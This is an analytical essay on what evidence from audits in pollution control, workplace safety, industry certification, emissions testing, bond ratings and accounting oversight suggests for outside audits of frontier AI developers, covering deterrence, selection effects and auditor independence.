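# What evidence on audits in other fields predicts for outside auditing of frontier AI developers

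## How an audit could change what an organization does

An audit is an outside party's check of an organization's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Accountants audit company books, engineers sample the gas from factory chimneys, and public officials inspect restaurant kitchens and hospital wards. The organization being audited is called the auditee. Others rely on the audit for assurance, meaning justified confidence that the auditee's claims are true.

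Audits have a mixed record. After government inspectors visited randomly chosen workplaces in California, injury rates there fell by 9.4 percent compared with similar workplaces that were not inspected (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*). In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to commission a yearly environmental audit, but the audits were mostly a formality. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent did (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Both regimes had a standard, a visit and a written result, so something else must explain the difference.

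*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and draws on older industries for the design. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had argued that policy on AI audits neglected the evidence from those industries.

The word "audit" can refer to several kinds of check. An inspection is a visit, usually by public officials who have a legal right to enter and often the power to penalize. Certification ends in a certificate that the auditee can show to customers. Both compare conduct with a standard, so both count as audits in the broad sense. Supervision, a banking term, means continuing examination by officials who can demand changes, as distinct from the written rules a bank must follow.

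Auditors also differ in how independent they are of the auditee. By convention, Raji and colleagues explain, a company conducts a first-party audit on itself, a contractual counterparty (or someone it hires) conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. They warn that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company checking itself if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few obligations afterwards.

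### The chain from check to change

An audit can change an organization's conduct through the threat of consequences only if five conditions hold. The auditor has to carry out the check, find the problem and report it truthfully. The report has to bring a consequence the organization cares about, such as a fine, a closure order or lost customers. And the organization has to be able to fix the problem, which takes money, skill and a known remedy.

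An audit can fail at any step, and some of these failures look alike from outside. Heyes (1994) notes that an inspector can visit a polluting firm and miss the breach, or detect it and still lack the evidence for a penalty. Accountants often combine discovery and reporting. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Separating the two helps when designing an audit because they need different fixes. Better instruments can help an auditor find a breach, but they don't help if the auditor then fails to report it. In Gujarat the problem was reporting, and Duflo and colleagues found that plants cut their emissions when a reform gave auditors incentives to report truthfully.

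### The deterrence inequality

Economists usually treat rule-breaking as a gamble. In the simplest model, which Heyes (1998) sets out in *Making Things Stick*, a firm that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk complies if the cost of complying is no greater than the chance of detection times the penalty. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, traces the approach to the economist Gary Becker's work of 1968. Splitting the chance of detection into the steps of the chain gives a more useful version. A firm complies when

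c < p × d × t × s

Here c is the cost of complying, p the chance of an audit, d the chance that the audit detects a breach, t the chance that the auditor reports the breach truthfully, and s the firm's expected loss after the report. The cost c depends on the firm's ability to fix the problem. If no remedy exists, c is effectively infinite and no threat will make the firm comply.

The factors on the right multiply, so one near zero can make the product small even when the others are large. Suppose a hypothetical plant would have to spend $100,000 a year to comply. Auditors visit half of all plants each year, detect eight in ten breaches and report nine in ten of those, and a reported breach costs the plant $500,000. The expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $180,000, so the plant complies. If the auditors report only one in ten detected breaches, the expected loss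 drops to $20,000 and the plant cheats. Auditing every plant every year would raise the expected loss only to $40,000, still less than the cost of complying. If auditors kept visiting half the plants, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to make cheating more expensive than complying.

Firms differ in what compliance costs them, so the share of an industry that complies is the share whose c falls below the product. A stricter regime therefore raises compliance a lot where many firms have a c just above the product, and very little where few do. The value of p also varies between firms in the same industry. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They suspect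 poor targeting, since the random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator had chosen itself. When the regulator used its own judgment, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* estimates that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random, though that figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment.

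Most real decisions are also matters of degree, such as how much a plant emits. Heyes's surveys point out that once a firm has decided to exceed a limit, the size of its breach depends on how steeply the penalty rises with each further unit, not on the penalty's overall level. A flat fine, however large, therefore gives a plant that has decided to exceed the limit no reason to keep the excess small.

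The auditee can also change the factors itself. In his 2000 survey, Heyes describes firms that make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector sampling at random is less likely to pick the dirty one. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage such concealment and can increase pollution, while more thorough inspections discourage it. Firms can also spend on lawyers to reduce a penalty, or move their riskiest work into a subsidiary with too few assets to pay one. So d and s depend partly on the auditee, and they may fall when a regulator raises p.

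### What the inequality leaves out

Taken literally, the inequality predicts far more cheating than researchers observe. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe the puzzle that most firms seem to comply even though regulators pose only a limited threat. Some scholars point to social norms and company culture. A 1988 model by the economist Winston Harrington still assumes that firms are self-interested, but has them deal with the regulator repeatedly. The regulator sorts firms into cooperative and uncooperative groups, so a breach costs a firm much more in the long run than a single fine. Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, review research on pollution, safety and tax and conclude that deterrence is important but cannot explain every pattern of behavior.

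Audits may also work by teaching. A manager who does not know a rule, or does not know that a machine is leaking, is not choosing to risk a penalty, and a visit that points out the problem may be enough to get it fixed. Shimshack's (2007) review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those with high awareness of the rules had compliance levels 28 percent higher than those with low awareness. Farmers who already care about compliance may read more rules, so the survey alone is weak evidence that awareness improves compliance. The review also cites a later finding that US facilities facing more complex hazardous-waste rules broke them more often. This finding is less open to the same objection because the facilities had not chosen their rules.

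This route requires fewer steps. The auditor has to come, find the problem and tell the auditee, but nobody else has to hear of it and no penalty has to follow. It therefore helps only when the auditee would want to fix the problem once aware of it. A friendly, confidential audit can do good if the auditee didn't know about the problem, but it will change nothing if the obstacle was the cost of fixing it.

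Enforcement also affects organizations that no auditor has visited. Specific deterrence is the effect of an audit or penalty on the organization that received it, and general deterrence is the effect on others that learn of it. In a survey of 233 US firms that Shimshack describes, 89 percent of respondents could recall some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent reported taking some environmental action after learning of one. Often they could not recall the size of the penalty. The researchers concluded that news of a fine works less by frightening managers than by reminding them of their obligations, or by reassuring them that others have to comply as well. Respondents may overstate their good behavior, but their often forgetting the size of the penalty is evidence against the idea that managers calculate p × d × t × s.

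### Recorded violations, true compliance and harm

Studies of audits measure three outcomes: recorded violations (the breaches auditors write down), true compliance (whether organizations actually meet the standard), and harm (what the standard exists to prevent, such as injuries, illness or dirty air). An audit regime can look like a success on one and a failure on another.

Compliance records are the easiest evidence to collect and the most misleading. An official finding of compliance usually means only that nobody has shown a breach. Heyes's 1998 survey cites a 1979 US government study which found that only 3 percent of the sources the Environmental Protection Agency had listed as meeting air emission standards actually met them. Heyes also points out that if an agency inspects less, its published compliance rate is likely to go up.

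Recorded violations can also rise while actual violations fall. Suppose 60 of 100 plants break a rule and auditors catch a fifth of them, recording 12 violations. A stricter regime then leads 20 of the 60 to comply, and auditors catch three-fifths of the remaining 40, recording 24 violations. The published figure has doubled even though actual violations have fallen by a third and harm has presumably fallen too.

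Police statistics show this happening in practice. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police records with a survey of victims in 21 areas of England and Wales from 2001 to 2008. Having more police reduced crime, but it also increased the share of crime, especially violent crime, that entered the records. A researcher using only the police figures would have badly underestimated how much the police reduced violent crime.

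True compliance can also be a poor measure of harm. An older US estimate that Heyes reports in the 2000 survey found that 65 percent of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but those sources were in violation only 11 percent of the time, and excess emissions were 10 percent of the standard. The pollution problem therefore looks much larger when measured by the share of violators than by excess emissions. Harm can also fall where compliance has little room to rise. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, find that enforcement reduces violations and also significantly reduces emissions. And a firm can comply fully with a badly chosen standard without reducing the danger.

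### How researchers isolate the effect of an audit

Comparing audited organizations with unaudited ones rarely shows what the audit changed. Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, which makes audited firms look bad, while firms that volunteer for certification may have been better run from the start. These preexisting differences are called selection effects. Researchers have four main ways to estimate the treatment effect, which is the change the audit itself causes.

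In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery which organizations get audited. With enough organizations, the audited and unaudited groups should be similar on average in everything else, including factors nobody measured, so any later difference between them is due to the audit or to chance. The Indian inspection study was a randomized trial. Arnold Ventures describes another in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. That trial involves a US federal program that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average.

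A natural experiment uses random, or nearly random, selection that somebody other than the researchers carried out. In one, Levine and colleagues compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not picked. They estimated that inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent (interval 8.3 to 51.3 percent). The data are about as consistent with a small benefit as with a large one, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

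Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. If injuries fall from 12 to 9 per hundred workers at inspected firms, and from 8 to 7 at uninspected ones over the same years, the estimated effect is a fall of 2, which is the drop of 3 minus the drop of 1 that would presumably have happened anyway. The US Department of Labor's review of the California study describes this sort of comparison between inspected and uninspected firms. Without a lottery, the method depends on the assumption that injuries in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if inspectors arrive after an unusually bad year, because injuries tend to fall after such a year even without an inspection.

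A cutoff design compares firms just above and just below a threshold that triggers an inspection. If an agency inspects every workplace with more than, say, ten injuries per hundred workers, firms at 10.1 and 9.9 are nearly the same, but only the first is inspected. Comparing them comes close to assigning inspections at random, provided that firms cannot manipulate their numbers to fall on one side of the threshold. The result applies to firms near the threshold and may not hold for the safest or the most dangerous.

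General deterrence is a problem for all four methods. If unaudited firms hear about the audits and improve their behavior too, the gap between audited and unaudited firms shrinks, and the study underestimates the regime's effect.

### Frontier AI developers and what there is to audit

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for judging and limiting the severe risks of its models, and an auditor could use it as a standard for checking the developer's conduct. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Evaluations supply evidence for an audit, but Brundage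 and colleagues argue that they cannot support every safety claim on their own, because risk also comes from a company's computing hardware, security and decision-making, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer has used it. They define frontier AI auditing more broadly, as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. In the inequality, a good model evaluation raises d for one kind of problem and does not change p, t or s.

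## Why certified firms look better than certification makes them

Voluntary certification tends to attract firms that were already well run, because they can pass the audit with little extra work, while a badly run firm would have to spend heavily or risk failing. This selection effect can make certified firms look much better than uncertified ones even if the audits improve nothing.

In an imaginary industry of 100 firms, certification has no effect on incidents. Forty safe firms have 2 incidents a year each, and the other 60 have 6 each. Eighty percent of the safe firms certify, as do 20 percent of the others. The 44 certified firms therefore include 32 safe ones and have 136 incidents a year, or 3.09 each. The 56 uncertified firms include only 8 safe ones and have 304 incidents, or 5.43 each. Certified firms have 43 percent fewer incidents per firm, even though certification changed nothing.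 With 100,000 firms in the same proportions, the gap would still be 43 percent, with a narrower confidence interval.

Certification can still give customers in this industry some assurance without making any firm safer. A customer who picks a supplier at random has a 40 percent chance of getting a safe one, compared with 73 percent for a customer who picks among certified firms. But a government that mistook the 43 percent for the benefit of certification and made certification compulsory would not reduce incidents. If every firm passed, customers would also lose the information the certificate had given them.

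### When poor performers join for cover

The bias can also make certified firms look worse than certification makes them. A company with a bad record has a lot to gain from a badge that outsiders take as a sign of good conduct. If nobody checks members closely, the badge is easy to get, and the program may fill up with such companies. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe part of the attraction as a form of insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice and was not negligent.

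Suppose that in the same industry certification does work, and prevents a quarter of the incidents at every firm that certifies. But now 80 percent of the accident-prone firms certify and only 20 percent of the safe ones. The 56 certified firms would have had 5.43 incidents each without certification and have 4.07 with it. The 44 uncertified firms have 3.09. Certified firms look 32 percent worse, and a researcher might conclude that a useful program does harm. In both examples

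observed gap = effect of certification on the firms that certified + gap that would have existed anyway

In the second example the effect is −1.36 incidents and the preexisting gap is +2.34. The researcher sees only the sum, +0.98.

Comparing each firm with its own past avoids the need to find similar uncertified firms, but it introduces regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary year to follow an unusually bad one. Suppose a plant's incidents vary by luck between 3 and 9 a year, with an average of 6, and it seeks certification after a year with 9. The expected number the next year is 6, a third lower, even if certification has no effect. King and Lenox found a similar pattern in chemical emissions, where firms that polluted heavily for their size and sector tended to improve faster the following year. Luck may explain this, since a plant that has an accidental release one year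 may well not have one the next. Poor performers may also have been under more pressure, or have had cheap improvements still to make.

### Responsible Care without auditors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no emission targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outside auditor had to check. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

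King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Members of the program were larger than other chemical firms, better known (King and Lenox asked business students which names they recognized), and dirtier for their sector. So the program had attracted both companies with a reputation to protect and companies with high emissions to hide or reduce.

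King and Lenox then tested whether members cleaned up faster. In a regression that controlled for size, visibility and starting emissions, members improved more slowly than non-members. But members might have differed in ways the data did not capture, so they also ran a fixed-effects model, which controls for every difference between firms that stays constant over time. In that model, membership had no statistically significant effect. The estimate comes only from firms that joined or left the program during the study, and King and Lenox warned against concluding too firmly that membership did harm, though they were more confident that it had not helped.

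Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison could easily have made Responsible Care look effective. Yet after 1990 non-members improved faster than they had before, and members did not. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program led non-members to improve by drawing public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the program's effect on the industry. Their finding about membership is also uncertain because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

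Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrument makes a firm more or less likely to join but affects the outcome in no other way. Their main idea relies on a company joining as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more attractive, and Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so a researcher can use it to isolate the part of membership that is unrelated to conditions at the Louisiana plant.

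Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. The evidence that membership brought no benefit is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. The earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average change in pollution per employee in most versions of the model, and a 7 to 9 percent increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution in several. The method also fails if Dow's engineers apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, because the New Jersey pressure would then reduce pollution in Louisiana by a route other than membership.

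Membership did reduce accidents, according to *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), in which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They used the regulatory pressure that firms faced over pollution as an instrument, arguing that it made firms more likely to join but did not affect accidents at a given plant. This method gave a reduction of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100.

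The two methods find an effect in the same direction, but their estimates of its size differ more than fourfold. The larger estimate assumes that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join the program. This is debatable, because a company under that pressure might replace old valves and pipes, and so have fewer accidents, whether or not it joined. Matching avoids that assumption but cannot account for differences nobody measured. A program with no outside checks may still have taught firms to prevent accidents, which cost the firm money, without reducing routine emissions, which mostly harm other people. That would fit the distinction between teaching and deterrence, though neither paper establishes it on its own.

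### Expulsion and outside certification

A program can try to keep bad firms out by expelling members that don't comply. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programs in 2003, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in Lenox (2003), *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling noncompliant members. Lenox presents expulsion only as a likely explanation, which seems right because the four programs presumably differed in other ways too. Even if the explanation is correct, it concerns who joined. A cleaner membership makes the badge more informative, but it is not evidence that the program led any member to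 pollute less.

In 2002, the association behind Responsible Care announced that certification by independent auditors would become mandatory. It launched the system in 2005, with audits of headquarters and individual facilities, and required all members to complete them by the end of 2007. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that self-regulation programs work better when somebody impartial evaluates compliance and somebody with power disciplines members. According to a federal government report King cites, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

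The change comes close to a test of what an outside auditor adds, because the same companies belonged to the program with and without one. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used a difference-in-differences design to compare emissions at 821 plants, inside and outside the program, from 1996 to 2010. It also used instrumental variables, since firms still chose whether to belong. It found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar design to study accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

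Both studies could have missed a modest improvement. They also measure the combined effect of the audits and a new management-system standard, which the association introduced at the same time. Still, King and Lenox had suggested that outside verification might finally let Responsible Care achieve its promise, and the later data show no sign that it did so on emissions or accidents. The content of the certification may be part of the reason. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues explain that the association modeled it on ISO 14001, an environmental standard that requires a company to have a system for setting and pursuing goals but does not require any particular level of emissions.

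### Matching on what researchers can see

Certification to many management standards never became compulsory, so researchers often use matching, which pairs each certified firm with an uncertified one that resembled it before certification. In the first worked example, the 43 percent gap would disappear if a researcher knew which firms were safe and compared safe firms with safe firms and accident-prone firms with accident-prone ones. A researcher who knew only the firms' size and location might match them perfectly on both and still find most of the gap.

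Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used matching to study ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Exact matches on many characteristics are hard to find, so Levine and Toffel compared firms with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a firm with given characteristics will adopt the standard. Adoption was rare, at 0.6 percent of the observations used to estimate the scores (online appendix), so there were many non-adopters to choose from.

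Companies that adopted ISO 9001 went out of business far less often than matched companies that did not. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and payroll. The standard may have caused some of this, for instance by winning adopters new customers. But managers know things about their company's future that its past records seldom show. A manager who expects a big contract has more reason to seek certification than one who expects to close the plant next year, yet their companies can have the same propensity score. Matching is therefore most convincing when the records contain nearly everything that drives the decision to certify.

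The difference in survival also makes the growth figures harder to interpret. If certification kept some weak companies alive, the figures would understate its benefit, because similar companies without certification would have dropped out of the comparison. The figures would overstate the benefit if adopters survived because they were already stronger.

### Instruments, compulsion and lotteries

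Instruments can in principle remove the effect of unmeasured differences between firms, which matching cannot do, but they rely on an assumption that the data cannot fully check. A researcher with several instruments can test whether they give compatible answers, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did, but instruments that share a flaw may agree and still be wrong. Estimates from an instrument also mainly reflect the effect on firms whose decision to join depended on it. Even if membership did nothing for a company that joined because of trouble at one plant, it might have helped a company that would have joined anyway, or one that nothing would have persuaded to join.

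When certification is compulsory, firms no longer choose whether to certify, but researchers can be left with no uncertified firms to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a self-regulation program at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Comparing the whole industry with a different one reintroduces selection, this time between industries. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, so an industry with a code was probably in more trouble to begin with. New laws can also arrive at the same time and confound the comparison. Finally, a firm that certifies only because it must may do the minimum, so the effect of compulsory certification may differ from that of voluntary certification.

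A randomized rollout is the best remedy where it is possible. A regulator that planned to extend accreditation to every hospital in a country could draw lots for the order and compare hospitals that went early with those still waiting. A certifier with more applicants than it can audit at once could do the same with its waiting list, although the result would hold only for the kinds of organizations that seek certification. The comparison ends once everyone has had a turn, so it may miss benefits that appear slowly. Organizations on the waiting list may also start preparing early, which shrinks the measured effect.

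A lottery also needs many firms to give a reliable comparison. If four of ten firms are safe, incident rates are the same as before, and five firms are certified by lottery, then about a quarter of the time at least three of the four safe firms will be certified. When that happens, the certified group will have at least 31 percent fewer incidents than the other group, even if certification does nothing. There are few enough frontier AI developers for this to be a real obstacle.

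### Reading a comparison between volunteers and others

A raw comparison of certified and uncertified firms is still informative if the reader can work out which firms had most reason to volunteer. If good performers had most reason to join but certified firms do no better than the rest, the program probably achieves little. It probably works, perhaps by more than the figures suggest, if certified firms do better even though poor performers had most reason to join. When the result points the same way as the selection, the comparison is very weak evidence, because selection alone could have produced it. The faster growth of ISO 9001 adopters is weak evidence for this reason, to the extent that matching missed their better prospects. The same problem applies to the finding that Responsible Care members were dirtier than other firms, so the studies had to look at changes over time and use instrumental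 variables.

The gap that selection produces depends on how much more often safe firms volunteer than others do. In the first worked example, 80 percent of safe firms and 20 percent of the others certified, which produced a 43 percent gap. If the shares had been 50 and 30 percent, the gap would have been only 17 percent. So when good and bad firms in an industry volunteer at similar rates, a very large gap is harder to dismiss as selection.

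Several years of records from before any firm joined are usually the most useful extra information. If the firms that later joined already outperformed the others by the same amount in those years, the gap reflects selection, whether they went on to get a certificate or, like some AI companies, to sign a public pledge. If the gap opened only after they joined, certification becomes a plausible cause, subject to the usual assumptions of a difference-in-differences comparison.

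## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Making an audit compulsory removes self-selection, but outsiders still learn little from the result if the auditor has a reason to please the auditee. In Gujarat, where auditors passed most of the dirty plants, audits were compulsory but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. This auditee-pays model, which is also normal in financial accounting and much of certification, gives the auditor a conflict of interest because reporting a breach may mean losing a customer.

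An auditor who cares only about money will report a breach truthfully if

b × L > r × V + m

Here b is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L is the auditor's loss from exposure. On the other side, r is the extra chance of losing the client after a bad report, V is the value of that client's future business, and m is the cost of taking real measurements instead of inventing them. If the condition fails for most auditors, the chance of a truthful report (t in the deterrence inequality) will be low.

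### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because it thought state inspections had failed. An auditor visited each plant three times a year and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

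Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of the plants under the new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the results. Engineering colleges then did independent repeat measurements, called backchecks, for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same places with the same methods. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the colleges came unannounced. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

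If every visit carried an independent 20 percent chance of a backcheck and an auditor falsified readings on ten visits, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one of those visits was backchecked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took backcheck readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. The colleges found 56 percent of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 85 percent, so about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new rules, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as 39 percent of the auditors' readings for particulate matter under the new rules were just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), compared with 14 percent of backcheck readings.

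About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants, excluding those in a separate experiment on inspections. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The size of the overall effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good evidence that those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

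### Same auditors, different reports

Auditors had volunteered for the new system, so it might have produced better reports simply by attracting better auditors. But 9 of 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues added auditor fixed effects, which compare each firm only with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Without the fixed effects, the difference was 15 points. The auditors evidently knew how to find pollution and reported it when they had reason to.

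Another version of the test, which compared auditors' readings directly with backchecks to allow for real differences in pollution, is less conclusive. The within-auditor estimate was 0.15 standard deviations. If the true effect were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 12 percent of the time. This version had less data because far fewer plants had backchecks.

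The experiment's main limit is that it tested all four changes as one package, because there were too few plants to test each separately. Two comparisons that did not rely on the lottery offer clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy-linked pay began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a backcheck.

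The auditor's inequality helps explain why each part of the reform may depend on the others. Paying more without backchecks would leave b close to zero. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000, so an auditor sure of escaping detection would have made more money by accepting the higher pay and continuing to invent numbers. Random assignment brings r close to zero, but inventing numbers is still cheaper than measuring. Backchecks raise b, but a reputation for leniency still attracts business if plants can choose their auditors.

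Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they note that the backcheckers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### When customers choose but cannot bargain over price

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose the testing station. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations there from 2007 to 2010. Most stations also repair cars, and yearly service and repairs on one popular model cost about $2,200, while the test fee was $11 or $27. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back for the next year's test. Stations therefore had good reason to be lenient,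 even though they earned the same fee for a pass and a fail.

Pass rates were 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a station, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage. About 7 percent of cars fail, so that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby at 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. This suggests that the increase elsewhere was not due to other differences between places with many stations and places with few. Competition also had almost no effect on results for cars built from 2001 on, for which stricter test rules made cheating harder.

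The one-in-a-hundred figure measures only the effect of one more rival. Even a station with no rivals nearby wants its customers to return, so total leniency may be much greater. In 2010 New York state officials made nearly 7,000 open and covert checks on stations and revoked 66 licenses. A fixed fee and a moderate risk of exposure were evidently not enough to prevent leniency while customers could still choose their station.

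### When the payer changes

The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while S&P still charged investors. In 1974 S&P began charging issuers too. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it and rose to the same level afterwards.

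S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to please the issuer was greatest. The rise alone does not show that its ratings became less accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before, but a general correction would probably have raised ratings on other bonds as well. The evidence is still limited to one switch by one agency.

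Global brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and sometimes the factory has to pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported an average of 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid, 8 percent fewer than the 6.5 they reported when the brand paid. The study used factory fixed effects, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the gap. Nobody reinspected the factories to check the auditors' work, so we don't know how many violations either kind of audit missed.

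The gap is modest compared with what happened in Gujarat, possibly because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little power to replace an auditor it disliked. Together with the New York results, this suggests that letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than making it pay for the audit. But the studies measure different things in different industries, and none of them tested choice and payment separately.

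### Inspecting the auditors

Companies could also keep paying their auditors while someone else checks the auditors' work, which raises b and L but doesn't change r or V. The United States took this approach after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Audit firms had previously reviewed one another, but in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects, and can penalize, the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others every three years.

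Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether public oversight of auditors made company accounts more believable to investors in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). If investors trust reported profits more, an unexpectedly high or low figure should move the share price more. They measured how far prices moved in the three days around an earnings announcement, relative to the size of the surprise. This response grew by almost 20 percent, according to their 2015 working paper, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*.

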